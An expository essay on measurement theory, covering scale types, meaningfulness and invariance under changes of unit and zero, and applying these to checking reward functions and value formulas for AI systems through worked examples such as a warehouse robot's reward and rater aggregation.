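# When a Scalar Formula for Value Is Meaningful: The Test from Measurement Theory

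## Scales of measurement and reward functions

Measurement theory studies how numbers represent things and which conclusions about those things the numbers support. Temperature is its standard example. If yesterday's high was 20 degrees Fahrenheit and today's is 40, "today is twice as warm" is true in Fahrenheit but false in Celsius, where the highs are −6.67 and 4.44. "Today is warmer" is true on both scales, and on any other that gives hotter things higher numbers.

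The ratio of two temperature changes is the same in Fahrenheit and Celsius, unlike the ratio of two temperatures. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, take three days with highs of 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit. The rises are 19 and 20 degrees, a ratio of 0.95. In Celsius the rises are about 10.6 and 11.1 degrees, and the ratio is again 0.95. Ratios of temperatures depend on where each scale's zero was placed, but subtracting one temperature from another cancels that choice.

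People who build AI systems often have to combine several facts about what is good, or what people prefer, into one number for the system to increase. They may add, average, weight or multiply. If changing the unit of measurement reverses how the number ranks two courses of action, the ranking depends on the choice of unit, and the facts about value don't determine it.

### How numbers come to represent things

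A scale is a rule that assigns numbers to things so that relations among the numbers mirror relations among the things. Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, explain the idea with a pan balance. Put one object in each pan, and the heavier one sinks. Put two objects in the same pan, and they act as a single heavier object. No numbers have come in yet. To measure mass is to find a function f that gives every object a positive number and meets two conditions:

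- f(x) ≥ f(y) exactly when x is at least as heavy as y;
- f(x and y together) = f(x) + f(y).

A representation theorem is a proof that such a function exists if the observations follow certain rules. Hermann von Helmholtz gave plausible rules for mass in 1887, and the mathematician Otto Hölder tightened them in 1901. The theorem allows anyone to calculate with the numbers and apply the results to the objects.

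A second kind of result, the uniqueness theorem, establishes how much the numbers can change and still represent the same quantity. For mass, only the unit can change. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, prove this in a few lines for a simple case, a stock of objects that all balance one another. Any acceptable function f must give each object the same number, f(a), and so must give a pile of n objects the number n × f(a). Another acceptable function g gives the same pile n × g(a). The ratio of the two numbers is the same for every pile because n cancels, so the functions differ only in their unit, as measurements in grams and pounds do.

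Measurement theorists call this sort of change an admissible transformation. It changes the numbers but preserves everything the scale represents. The class of admissible transformations determines the scale's type. Suppes and Zinnes insist that one cannot tell a scale's type from the numbers alone. The figures 1, 2 and 3 might be finishing places in a race, temperatures, or counts of eggs, and one has to know which relations they represent to know which changes are admissible. The same is true of a 0.7 that a program has stored as the value of an outcome.

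### The types of scale

The usual list of scale types comes from the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science, appointed in 1932, spent seven years debating whether human sensation could be measured, with Stevens's loudness scale as its test case. According to Narens and Luce, a majority declared that psychology could have no fundamental measurement, because sensations could not be combined the way weights can be combined in a pan. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that measurement did not depend on physical addition. He classified scales by which transformations left them still serving their purpose, and distinguished four types: nominal, ordinal, interval and ratio.

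Nominal numbers, such as those on football shirts, carry no information about better or worse, so the table omits them. It gives the five scale types that bear on value. Stevens did not include difference or absolute scales, and he classed counting as a ratio scale. Suppes and Zinnes include both missing types. In the table, "utility" means a number that represents how good or how preferred an outcome is.

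| Scale | Admissible transformation | Everyday example | Value example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any increasing relabelling | Hardness of minerals, by which scratches which | One person's ranking of outcomes from worst to best |
| Interval | x becomes ax + b, with a positive | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit | Utility inferred from choices between gambles |
| Difference | x becomes x + b | The calendar year, once everyone counts in the same years | A score that predicts people's choices from score differences alone |
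| Ratio | x becomes ax, with a positive | Mass, or a person's age | Welfare measured from a level that is neither good nor bad for the person |
| Absolute | None | The number of people in a room | The probability that a person prefers one answer to another |

The fewer transformations a scale admits, the more information its numbers carry. Difference and ratio scales in the table are both stricter than interval scales, but neither is stricter than the other. A difference scale fixes the unit but not the zero, while a ratio scale fixes the zero but not the unit. Taking logarithms turns a ratio scale into a difference scale, since log(ax) = log a + log x, and a change of unit becomes an added constant.

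Luce and Suppes explain why probability belongs in the last row, as an absolute scale. If we know only which events are more probable than others, and that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add, then probability is on a ratio scale, like mass, and an event could have probability 50.1. Independence adds a further relation, since the joint probability of independent events is the product of their separate probabilities. An event X that is certain to occur is independent of itself, so P(X) = P(X) × P(X), which only 0 and 1 satisfy. The impossible event has probability 0, so P(X) must be 1. This fixes the unit and turns the ratio scale into an absolute one.

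The entries in the value column depend on more assumptions than the everyday ones. Welfare is on a ratio scale only if some level of it is neither good nor bad for a person and there is evidence of where that level lies. Stevens was careless about this kind of claim in his own field. Narens and Luce complain that he gave no argument for why his particular scale types should arise, and that he assumed his method of asking people to estimate loudness yielded a ratio scale.

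Later axiomatic work supplied much of what was missing, above all the three volumes of *Foundations of Measurement* by David Krantz, Duncan Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky, which began to appear in 1971. Mayo-Wilson's *Measured Inference* summarizes the theorems as showing that if certain relations hold among things that have some attribute, the permissible scales for that attribute must belong to one of a few types. The theorems hold even for an attribute that nobody could measure in practice, which makes them useful for a subject like value, but they don't establish whether value has the required structure.

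Philosophers have often criticised the theory behind these theorems as an account of what measuring is. Heilmann (2015), in *A New Interpretation of the Representational Theory of Measurement*, proposes to set that dispute aside and treat the theory as a library of theorems about when numbers can represent qualitative relations. Checking a formula for value requires only these theorems.

### Meaningful, meaningless and false

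Suppes and Zinnes define a statement as meaningful if and only if its truth value stays the same under every admissible transformation of the scales in it. For temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit, "Today is warmer than yesterday" is meaningful but "Today is twice as warm as yesterday" is not, because these are interval scales and moving the zero can change the second sentence from true to false.

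A statement that fails the test is meaningless, which is different from being false. The mathematician Fred Roberts, quoted in *Ratios and Meaningfulness in Measurement* (Fisher, 2008), gives the example "I weigh more than the elephant in the zoo". This statement is meaningful because it is false in every unit of weight. *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic* (Suppes, 1959) gives the meaningless example "the mass of the sun is greater than 10⁶". Because it specifies no unit, no observation or proof could settle whether it or its negation is true. Similarly, more data can correct a false statement about value but cannot settle whether a meaningless one is true.

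Naming the unit gives a numerical comparison a truth value. "Today's temperature in Fahrenheit is twice yesterday's", for example, is either true or false. Mayo-Wilson distinguishes such scale-specific claims from scale-free ones. "Ada's height in inches is more than twice Boris's" is scale-specific, while "Ada is more than twice as tall as Boris" is scale-free. A scale-free claim has a truth value only if all its scale-specific versions agree, as they do for height. Comparisons between numbers inside a computer program, such as "7.2 is larger than 6.9", are always scale-specific. But a designer wants to conclude that one behaviour is better than another, which is a scale-free claim, so naming the unit does not support it.

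Fisher thinks the usual verdict on temperature is mistaken. He argues that 40 degrees Fahrenheit really is twice 20 because it is twice as far from 0 degrees Fahrenheit, and the ratio is still two to one when those distances are converted to Celsius (22.22 and 11.11 degrees). The arithmetic is right, but it supports a different claim, about distances from a reference point that Fisher has named. Such claims are meaningful on an interval scale, but the original claim did not include a reference point. Anyone who wants to call one outcome twice as good as another can make the same repair, but must specify the reference point and justify choosing it.

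Passing the test may not be enough to make a formula meaningful. Suppes and Zinnes allow that their definition may give only a necessary condition, and Narens and Luce regard a full account of meaningfulness as unfinished. A meaningful formula can also be a terrible one. For example, the rule "Prefer whichever outcome leaves this person worse off" ranks outcomes the same way under every change of unit and zero.

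### Reward, return and policy

Work on AI has begun to use these terms. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) classes a model's leaderboard rank as ordinal and the energy used to train it as a ratio quantity. Both are measurements of AI systems, whereas a formula for value gives the number that a system learns to increase.

In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI systems, that number is the reward, which the system receives for a step or a response. When a task takes many steps, the return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. Designers often discount later rewards, so that the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, with γ between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the policy, the system's rule for choosing actions or responses, to raise the return the system can expect on average.

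The designer of a robot that moves glassware around a warehouse might set a reward of −1 for every minute the job takes and −5 for every item the robot breaks, with no discounting. A careful policy that finishes in 30 minutes and breaks nothing has a return of −30. A hasty policy that finishes in 12 minutes and breaks two items has a return of −12 − 10 = −22, so training favours the hasty policy.

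If a colleague rewrites the code to record time in hours but leaves the 5 unchanged, the careful policy's return becomes −0.5 and the hasty one's becomes −0.2 − 10 = −10.2. Training now favours the careful policy, even though both policies take as long and break as much as before.

The error is treating the 5 as a pure number. It was an exchange rate of five minutes per broken item, so it should have become one twelfth when time was measured in hours. With that correction, the hasty policy gets about −0.37 against −0.5 and ranks higher again, as it did in minutes. The two costs then share a unit, so they can be rescaled only together, by the same factor. Multiplying the whole reward by 60, or by any other positive constant, doesn't change the order of the policies. Whether a glass is worth five minutes is a real question about value, and the designer needs evidence to answer it.

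For many tasks, such as giving a helpful answer to a medical question, nobody can write down a rule like the robot's. Chatbot developers therefore collect human judgments, often by showing people two responses and asking which is better. They use these judgments to train a reward model, which predicts a reward for any response. The chatbot is the policy, and training pushes it towards responses that score well. In the most common design, the predicted choice between two responses depends only on the difference between their scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. This is why the table lists these scores as a difference scale.

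People who use a dubious index can allow for its flaws. A hospital manager who sees two wards scored at 71.3 and 71.2 may call it a tie, or ask where the decimals came from. An optimiser, meaning any procedure that searches for whatever makes a number largest, acts on every difference in the reward, whether that difference reflects value or comes from an arbitrary unit. It also covers far more options than the designer compared by hand. If time is measured in hours and the 5 is left unchanged, the best policy for the warehouse robot will spend up to five hours to save a single glass, even though nobody judged a glass to be worth that much time.

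## Testing a formula by changing units and zero points

The warehouse robot's designer could have caught the faulty reward by rewriting it in hours and checking whether the two policies changed places. The same check works for any formula for value. It takes six steps:

1. Write down the verdict that the formula should deliver: a ranking, a ratio, or a comparison with a threshold.
2. List everything that goes into the formula, constants included.
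3. State the scale type of each input.
4. Say which scales may change separately and which only together.
5. Apply the admissible transformations.
6. See whether the verdict can change.

The verdict comes first because a formula can support one conclusion but not another. Adams, Fagot and Robinson proposed in *A Theory of Appropriate Statistics* (1965) that a statistic is appropriate only relative to particular statements about it. Suppose the temperature averages 15 °C over a week in Paris and 10 °C in Oslo. "Paris was warmer on average" remains true in Fahrenheit, but "Paris was 1.5 times as warm" does not. "Oslo averaged more than 12" is false in Celsius but becomes true in Fahrenheit, where the average is 50, if the 12 is left unchanged. The 12 is also a temperature, and converting it to 53.6 keeps the statement false.

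Constants such as that 12, or the robot's 5, go on the list because they may have units of their own.

Step 4 needs the most judgment. *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again* quotes Fred Roberts's version of the definition of meaningfulness, which covers "every scale in the statement" but leaves the user to work out whether those scales can change independently. The lengths of two tables share a unit because one tape measures both, so anyone who converts one length from centimetres to inches must convert the other too. Two people's ratings share a unit only if some evidence links a point on one person's scale to a point on the other's.

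In steps 5 and 6, a single reversal is enough to fail a formula. Showing that a formula passes takes a proof, because ten changes of unit without a reversal don't rule out a reversal on the eleventh. The usual method is to use letters for the conversion factors and check whether they cancel.

### Two raters with separate scales

In an example from Narens and Luce, two raters score two options, a and b, and the formula should rank the options. Each rater uses a ratio scale, and the raters' units are independent, so the two scales may change separately. The table shows the original scores, and again after multiplying the first rater's by 10 and the second's by 2.

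| | First rater | Second rater | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, original | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.45 |
| b, original | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.73 |
| a, rescaled | 20 | 6 | 13 | 10.95 |
| b, rescaled | 30 | 2 | 16 | 7.75 |

The arithmetic mean ranks a above b on the original scores and b above a on the rescaled ones. The geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product, ranks a above b both times.

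If the first rater's scores are multiplied by r and the second's by s, the arithmetic mean is higher for a when 2r + 3s > 3r + s, which simplifies to 2s > r. The ranking by arithmetic mean therefore depends on the relative size of two units that the raters chose arbitrarily. The geometric means are √(6rs) and √(3rs), so the geometric mean is higher for a whatever positive values r and s take.

The first rater scores b one unit above a, and the second scores a two units above b. Comparing these differences requires knowing how many of one rater's units equal one of the other's, and the scores don't include that information. The geometric mean doesn't need this conversion because it compares ratios. The first rater gives b 1.5 times a's score and the second gives a three times b's, so a has the higher geometric mean.

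A different answer at step 3 or step 4 would change the result. If the raters shared a unit, the only admissible change would be to multiply both raters' scores by the same factor, and the arithmetic mean would be higher for a whatever the factor. If the second rater's zero were arbitrary, one could add 10 to that rater's scores. The products would then be 2 × 13 = 26 for a and 3 × 11 = 33 for b, so the geometric mean would be higher for b instead of a. The geometric mean therefore passes the test only when both zeros are real. Passing does not show that multiplying is a good way to combine values.

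A formula that fails the test in general can still rank a particular pair of options in a way that doesn't depend on the units. If option a had scored 4 and 3 and option b had scored 3 and 1, both raters would have put a ahead, and no change of units could have reversed the ranking by arithmetic mean. The units matter only where the raters disagree. Someone choosing between two options can check whether they do, but an optimiser compares so many options that its formula has to pass for all of them.

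### Which numbers survive on an interval scale

Some verdicts are numerical, such as "this plan is twice as good as that one". For interval scales, *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (Shilov, Elokda and colleagues, 2025) identifies all the numbers of this kind that stay the same when the units and zero points change, at least among those that ordinary arithmetic can produce. The paper studies power grids, traffic networks and similar systems in which a controller minimises one figure that combines many users' costs.

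Take n values w₁, …, wₙ on a single interval scale. Let q be a rational function of them, meaning one polynomial in the values divided by another. Suppose q keeps the same numerical value whenever every w becomes aw + b, with a positive. The lemma states that q must then be a rational function of ratios of differences, that is, of terms of the form

(wᵢ − wⱼ) / (wₖ − wₗ).

Conversely, every rational expression in such ratios survives. That half is easy to see: subtraction removes b, and division removes a.

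Shilov and colleagues prove the other half with the algebra of matrix groups, but a shorter argument gives the idea. If no change of unit or zero affects q, we can put the zero at w₁ and choose the unit so that w₂ becomes 1, swapping the two first if w₂ is smaller. Every other value wᵢ then becomes (wᵢ − w₁)/(w₂ − w₁) while q stays the same, so q depends only on these ratios.

Two different values on an interval scale yield no informative number, because a suitable choice of zero point and unit turns any such pair into 0 and 1. Three values yield one independent number, the ratio of two of their differences. For example, if three outcomes have utilities 10, 40 and 50, the step from worst to middle is 0.75 of the step from worst to best. Under the change x → 2x + 7, the utilities become 27, 87 and 107, and the fraction is still 60/80 = 0.75.

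The test also applies to how engineers report progress. "The new controller improves the objective by 20 per cent" divides a difference by a level, so on an interval scale the percentage depends on where the zero is. "The new controller closes 60 per cent of the gap between the old one and the best one known" uses a ratio of differences, so the percentage stays the same when the unit or zero point changes. Shilov and colleagues recommend claims of this second kind, for example that moving from outcome v to outcome x is t times as large an improvement as moving from v to y.

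The lemma applies to formulas whose numerical value must stay the same, which is a stronger requirement than keeping a ranking. The average of 10 and 40 is 25, and after the same change it is 57, so an average is not a function of ratios of differences. But if one average on a shared interval scale is higher than another, it stays higher when the same change is applied to both. A designer who needs only a ranking can therefore use some formulas that don't meet the lemma's condition, including the average.

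### Constants that carry a unit

Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, argues that it is often too hasty to reject a formula because it fails the test. The essay reviews *Measuring Social Welfare*, a book by the legal scholar Matthew Adler on rules for ranking distributions of well-being. Adler holds that such a rule must give the same ranking under every admissible rescaling of well-being. Nebel agrees, and compares breaking this principle to being willing to run a distance when it is given in miles but not when it is given in kilometres.

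The dispute is over a stricter condition that many theorists infer from it, which Nebel calls multiplicative invariance. It says that multiplying everyone's well-being by the same positive number must not change the ranking. This seems to follow immediately. Suppose a util is a unit of well-being and a shmutil is a smaller unit, with k shmutils to the util. Rewriting a distribution in shmutils multiplies every number by k. If that changed the ranking, we would have to find out whether well-being really comes in utils or in shmutils, and nobody believes there is such a fact.

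A number that measures well-being can double for two reasons. Someone may have halved the unit, which leaves people as well off as before, or people may have become twice as well off. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out in 1977 that the standard invariance conditions treat these two cases alike.

Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, give a case where confusing a change of unit with a change in well-being leads to the wrong choice. Two people have well-being 40 and 70 in outcome x, and 50 and 50 in outcome y. A rule picks the outcome with the larger total, unless somebody falls below a threshold, in which case it gives priority to the worst off. If the threshold is, say, 30, the rule picks x, by 110 to 100. Suppose everyone's well-being then halves, to 20 and 35 in x and 25 and 25 in y. Both outcomes now leave somebody below 30, so the rule picks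 y, where the worst off have 25 rather than 20. If we then halve the unit, the figures return to 40, 70, 50 and 50, although nobody's life has improved. A rule that uses only the numbers must return to x. If we also convert the threshold, from 30 old units to 60 new ones, the rule still picks y, as it should.

Morreau and Weymark's remedy is to record the scale alongside the numbers and let each scale have its own ranking rule. Nebel objects that this gives up on finding one rule that works whichever scale people use, and proposes applying a single rule to quantities, such as 2 utils, instead of numbers, such as 2. Physics already does this. In "force equals mass times acceleration", the mass is 5 kilograms, not 5. Some operations that work on numbers don't work on quantities. For example, one can't add a mass to the square of a mass. Someone who ignores this could multiply the numbers for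 masses of 5 and 2 kilograms, add the number for a mass of 3 kilograms, and get 13. The same calculation in grams gives 10,003,000, and no conversion factor links the two results. Physicists call the check for such errors dimensional analysis, and Falmagne and Narens (1983) regard its methods as a form of the test for meaningfulness.

A formula for quantities may contain constants that are themselves quantities. Nebel illustrates this with trees that start at one metre and double in height every year. Ann grows one tree for one year and another for two, so her trees average 3 metres. Bob grows two trees for a year and nine months each, so his average about 3.4 metres. If all the growing times are multiplied by 12, the ranking reverses: Ann's trees average more than 8 million metres and Bob's about 2 million. This doesn't make the year a natural unit of time, because the trees' growing times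 have changed, not just the unit. The growth factor is 2 raised to the power t/(1 year). Rewriting t in months turns the constant into 12 months and leaves every height the same, but growing the trees for 12 times as long changes their heights and may well change whose average is higher.

The same thing happens in objectives for AI systems. Suppose an assistant should save its user time, and the first hour saved in a day matters more than the fifth. The designer scores each day as log(1 + u), where u is the time saved that day, and adds up the daily scores. Adding 1 keeps the score defined on days when the assistant saves nothing, since log 0 does not exist. Plan A saves one hour on each of two days. Plan B saves three and a half hours on one day and nothing on the other. With u in hours, A scores log 2 + log 2 = log 4 and B scores log 4.5, so B scores higher. With u in minutes, A scores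 log 61 + log 61 = log 3,721 and B scores log 211, so A scores higher.

The formula fails because of the 1. Only a time can be added to a time, so the 1 stood for an hour in the first calculation and a minute in the second. With the constant written out, the formula is log(1 + u/k), where k is an amount of time and u/k is a pure number. As long as the programmer converts k along with u, B wins if k is one hour and A wins if k is one minute, whether the code uses hours or minutes.

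The designer now has to justify the choice of k. When the assistant has already saved a time u, an extra minute saved is worth an amount proportional to 1/(k + u), which falls to half its starting value when u reaches k. So k is the amount of time the assistant must save in a day before another minute is worth half as much to the user as the first. A beats B exactly when k is below 40 minutes, so a user who prefers A gives the designer information about k. The decision to store times in minutes gave no such information.

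Without the 1, k doesn't affect the ranking of plans that cover the same number of days, because log(u/k) equals log u − log k, and subtracting log k for each day changes every plan's total by the same amount. But k can affect the ranking when the number of terms varies. Nebel notes that the logarithms of two 1s and of three 1s both add up to 0, but doubling every number makes the totals log 4 and log 8.

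### The case for a stricter requirement

If a designer may always add a constant to a formula, it can seem that no formula ever fails the test. For example, the two raters' arithmetic mean passes once someone declares an exchange rate between their scores. *Ethics without numbers* (Nebel, 2023) sets out a general, principled way to forbid adding constants to make a formula pass, and then argues against it.

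The requirement is that a real change in everyone's well-being must never alter a ranking if the change is an automorphism. An automorphism is a one-to-one mapping of the possible levels of well-being onto themselves that preserves every relation among them (their order and, where the scale has them, their differences or sums). On a ratio scale, doubling all levels is an automorphism. If we treated the time saved by the assistant's plans as well-being, the requirement would rule out log(1 + u/k) for every k. When k is one hour, B beats A, but if both plans saved twice as much time, A would beat B, log 9 to log 8.

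One argument for the requirement is that a rule violating it would make the correct ranking unknowable. People seem to find out how well off someone is only by comparison, either with other people or with other ways that person's life might have gone. If so, nobody could distinguish a world from one in which everyone is twice as well off, and nobody could know the correct ranking if the rule ranked options differently in the two worlds. On a bolder version of this argument, there is only one world, described in two ways. Some philosophers of physics hold the same view of mass. They think there are only relations of more and less massive, so "everything has twice the mass it actually has" describes no real possibility. The last argument is parsimony, since a rule without special levels or intervals posits less than a rule with them.

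Nebel answers that nothing guarantees that people can know the correct ranking, and that much of it would still be knowable, such as the cases where one option is better for everyone. The comparison with mass also fails, because physicists know the laws and infer from them that a universal doubling of mass would be undetectable. In ethics the laws themselves are in dispute, so no one can assume in advance that doubling everyone's well-being would make no difference to what is better. People can also judge that one option is better before they know anyone's level of well-being, and use that judgment as evidence about the rule. Nebel grants that parsimony counts for something, but denies that it settles the matter against a rule with strong independent support.

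Nebel seems right that the requirement does not follow from the absence of a natural unit. But the argument from knowledge still has force for a designer, who has to set a value for k. If u is time, money or broken glasses, the unit is public and users' choices can narrow down k, as a preference for plan A does. But if u is a utility with an arbitrary unit, nobody can tell from "k = 3 utils" what to look for. Nebel gives an extreme example, a rule that picks one particular utility function for each person, out of all those that represent the person's ranking equally well, and adds them up. Such a rule has a special constant for every level of well-being, and Nebel doubts that any morally significant relation could match it.

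A designer can avoid this by tying the constant to outcomes that anyone can identify. Let w₀ be the utility of one named outcome and w₁ the utility of a better one, and use

log(1 + (w − w₀)/(w₁ − w₀))

for outcomes at least as good as the first. The fraction is a ratio of differences, so it survives every change of unit and zero. What remains is to justify those two outcomes as the reference points.

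The reference points must also stay fixed. Setting the zero at the lowest level of well-being in any available option avoids negative numbers, but Nebel shows that, under a rule that adds square roots of well-being, adding an option can then reverse the ranking of two others. Suppose Ann and Bob are equally miserable. One option improves both lives by 1 unit, and another improves only Bob's, by 3. With the zero at the lowest level in these two options, they are (1, 1) and (0, 3), and the square roots add up to 2 and 1.73, so the rule favors helping both. Now add an option that makes both lives worse by 100 units. Nobody would choose it, but it lowers the zero by 100 units. The first two options become (101, 101) and (100, 103), the totals become 20.10 and 20.15, and the rule favors helping Bob alone.

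### Whether invariance is enough

Suppes and Zinnes left open whether their definition gives more than a necessary condition for meaningfulness, and there is good reason to think it does not. Ranking people by their weight plus their height fails the test, since pounds and inches can give a different order from kilograms and metres. Ranking them by weight times height passes, because any change of units multiplies every product by the same factor. Passing shows that the ranking does not depend on the choice of units, but the product may still not measure anything about a person.

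Whether one thing is twice another can depend on the measuring procedure, even when it doesn't depend on the unit. Marchant illustrates this in *Meaningless but useful information* with an example from the philosopher Brian Ellis. People ordinarily measure length by treating two rods laid end to end as their sum. One could instead lay the rods at right angles and treat the distance between their free ends as the sum. If a one-metre rod gets the number 1, a rod of about 1.41 metres then gets 2 and a two-metre rod gets 4. Both procedures produce a ratio scale, so changing the unit never affects which rods count as "twice as long", but the phrase is true of different pairs of rods under each procedure. Marchant concludes that one has to know both the measuring procedure and the admissible transformations, and that neither can be worked out from the other. The difficulty is worse for value, because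 there is no agreed procedure equivalent to laying rods end to end.

A rule's invariance is also poor evidence about what can be measured. Nebel cites a warning from the philosopher Isaac Levi that someone might adopt a rule that ignores comparisons between different people's levels of well-being because they think such comparisons are morally irrelevant, even though they consider them meaningful. The rule's invariance would then reflect a moral opinion. The test's result also depends on the scale types entered at step 3. If a designer declares a five-star rating to be on a ratio scale, the geometric mean of several ratings will pass, but that result is only as reliable as the declaration.

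Marchant thinks a statement that fails the test can still be useful if its scale is specified. In one example, survey respondents rate their agreement with "Greek food is the best" from 1 to 5, and agreement falls roughly in a straight line with distance from Greece. The straight line depends on an arbitrary spacing of the five answers, but it could still help the owner of a restaurant chain decide where to open. That is reasonable for a forecast, since the owner will soon learn whether the restaurants fill up. But an objective built on the same spacing treats the step from 4 to 5 as worth exactly as much as the step from 1 to 2, and no number of further survey answers on that scale would reveal a mistake.

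The test excludes a great many formulas. In 1959, Duncan Luce proposed, as a principle for building theories, that an admissible change in a formula's inputs should produce only an admissible change in its output. Falmagne and Doble (2016) take up this idea in *Meaningfulness as a 'Principle of Theory Construction'* and show that a requirement of this sort, combined with fairly weak further conditions, yields precise laws, including the Pythagorean theorem. Luce had to qualify the principle after criticism. In a 1962 reply that Nebel quotes, he held that scientists must either make do with very few types of law or include constants with units.

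The simplest case is a continuous formula that turns one ratio-scale quantity into a value on an interval scale. Without a constant that carries the input's unit, the formula can only be a power of the quantity or its logarithm, apart from a constant multiplier and an added constant. The expression log(1 + u) is neither, so if it appears in a reward function with u in hours or dollars, a reader can tell from its form that the 1 stands for an amount of time or money, and can ask the designer how much.

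## What evidence gives a value scale its unit or its zero

At step 3 of the test, the designer states the scale type of every input, and evidence can refute each statement. An ordinal utility requires only an order among the outcomes. An interval scale requires, in addition, that the differences between outcomes can be compared in size, and a ratio scale also requires a non-arbitrary zero.

Measurement theorists state each claim as a list of conditions on what people prefer or judge. Narens and Luce separate necessary conditions, which must hold if the scale exists, from structural ones, which only guarantee that there are enough objects to measure with. If people's preferences or judgments clearly violate a necessary condition, the scale doesn't exist. If a structural condition fails, for instance because no object is small enough to make up the difference between two others, the theorem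 that derives the scale from these conditions doesn't apply, but the scale may still exist.

### From an order to a number

An ordinal utility exists only if the ranking of outcomes is complete and transitive. Completeness means that of any two outcomes, at least one is at least as good as the other. Transitivity means that if a is at least as good as b, and b is at least as good as c, then a is at least as good as c. For a finite set of outcomes, these conditions are also enough, because we can assign each outcome the number of outcomes worse than it, which gives better outcomes higher numbers.

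If someone prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, their preferences are not transitive, and no utility function u can represent them, because u(a) would have to be greater than itself. Indifference can also fail to be transitive, though this is harder to notice. A coffee drinker may be indifferent between 100 grains of sugar and 101, between 101 and 102, and so on up to 500, yet clearly prefer 100 grains to 500. If indifference always meant equal utility, all the cups would have the same utility.

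Continuous quantities need one more condition, which Fishburn (1970) states exactly in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*. There must be a countable set of outcomes (one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on) such that whenever x is worse than y, some member of the set lies between them or ties with one of them. The real numbers have this property because the fractions are countable and there is a fraction between any two reals. Fishburn admits that the condition has no simple intuitive interpretation, and offers an easier one for outcomes made up of amounts of several goods, where more is always better. If y is better than x and worse than z, then a blend of x and z close enough to x must be worse than y, and a blend close enough to z must be better than y. Conditions of this kind are called continuity conditions.

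Strict lexical priority violates continuity. For example, the designer of a medical assistant might want to always rank the safer answer higher and use helpfulness only to break exact ties. If safety and helpfulness can each take any value from 0 to 1, no real-valued utility function represents a ranking like this, as the economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954.

To see why, suppose that some function u gave better answers higher numbers. At each safety level s, the most helpful answer (s, 1) is better than the least helpful one (s, 0), so there is a fraction between u(s, 0) and u(s, 1). At any higher safety level t, even the least helpful answer (t, 0) is better than (s, 1), so the gap at t lies wholly above the gap at s and contains a different fraction. Each safety level would therefore have its own fraction, which is impossible because there are uncountably many levels and only countably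 many fractions.

A single continuous quantity can cause the same problem. In an example of Fishburn's, the options are the numbers from −1 to 1. Numbers further from zero are better, and if two are equally far from zero, the positive one is better, so 0.4 beats −0.4. Each pair of a number and its negative needs its own gap on the value scale, with no other option's value between them, and there are again too many pairs to give each one a gap.

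A large weight on safety, as in 1,000s + h, only approximates the priority of safety. An answer that loses 0.0005 of safety and gains 1 of helpfulness still scores 0.5 higher. If the program records safety in steps of 0.01, any weight above 100 reproduces the priority exactly, because one step of safety then outweighs the whole range of helpfulness. With steps of 0.001, the weight has to exceed 1,000. The weight needed therefore depends on the rounding, which has nothing to do with value. A designer who means strict priority should store the two numbers separately and compare safety first, using helpfulness only to break ties.

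Probably few people who say that safety has strict priority over helpfulness mean it. If someone accepts even one trade that gives up a little safety for a large gain in helpfulness, they don't give safety strict priority. No finite set of choices can refute continuity, because every complete and transitive ranking of finitely many options has a utility function that represents it.

Completeness is easier to challenge. A student may be unable to rank a career as a violinist against one as a surgeon. We can test whether this is a tie by supposing that the violinist's pay rises slightly. If the careers were equally good, the violinist's would now be better. If the student still can't rank them, the careers were not tied.

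Fishburn proves that, under a condition like the one above, such preferences still have a function u that gives y a higher number than x whenever y is better than x. But a higher number no longer implies a better outcome. If the violinist's career gets 1 and the better-paid version gets 2, the surgeon's career can get 0, 1.5 or 3, because the student has ranked only the two violin careers against each other. An optimiser given any of these numbers for the surgeon's career will act on a comparison that the student never made.

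Sometimes two options can't be compared because information is missing. *Expected Utility from a Constructive Viewpoint* (Prasad, 2023) models people whose preferences depend on measurements of limited precision. Suppose one gamble pays 1 dollar for certain and another pays x dollars, where x lies somewhere between 0.9 and 1.1. A person who knows only this has no grounds yet for preferring either gamble or for being indifferent between them. A finer measurement that puts x between 1.02 and 1.06 establishes a preference for the second gamble, and no later refinement can reverse an established preference. The standard expected utility theorem fails in this setting. With an extra assumption about comparability, Prasad recovers a version in which a gamble's utility is a function of the unknown x instead of a single number. A designer who meets a missing comparison can therefore ask whether more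 facts would supply it, though for the student they might not.

### Gambles and the size of steps

An order doesn't reveal whether the step from worst to middle is larger than the step from middle to best. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern found a way to compare the steps by asking about gambles with known probabilities. Their theorem has several equivalent sets of axioms, and one of them is:

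- Preferences among gambles are complete and transitive.
- Independence: p is at least as good as q exactly when λp + (1 − λ)r is at least as good as λq + (1 − λ)r, for every gamble r and every λ above 0 and up to 1. Mixing the same thing into both gambles doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if p is better than q and q is better than r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q, and another mixture is worse than q.

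Anyone whose preferences meet these conditions ranks gambles by expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' utilities. The utility function is unique except for its unit and zero, so it is an interval scale.

Suppose an airline cancels a traveller's flight, and a booking assistant needs the traveller's utilities for three outcomes: a seat on another flight tonight (A), a train that arrives tomorrow morning (B) and a two-day wait (C). The assistant offers a choice between the train for certain and a standby ticket that gives A with probability p and otherwise C. The traveller takes the standby ticket when p is 0.9 and the train when p is 0.5. Further questions narrow the range until, at 0.7, the two are equally good. Then

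u(B) = 0.7u(A) + 0.3u(C).

So u(A) − u(B) is 0.3 of u(A) − u(C), and u(B) − u(C) is 0.7 of it. The ratio of the first difference to the second is therefore 3/7, and like any ratio of differences, it is the same on every admissible scale. If C is set at 0 and A at 1, the train (B) has utility 0.7.

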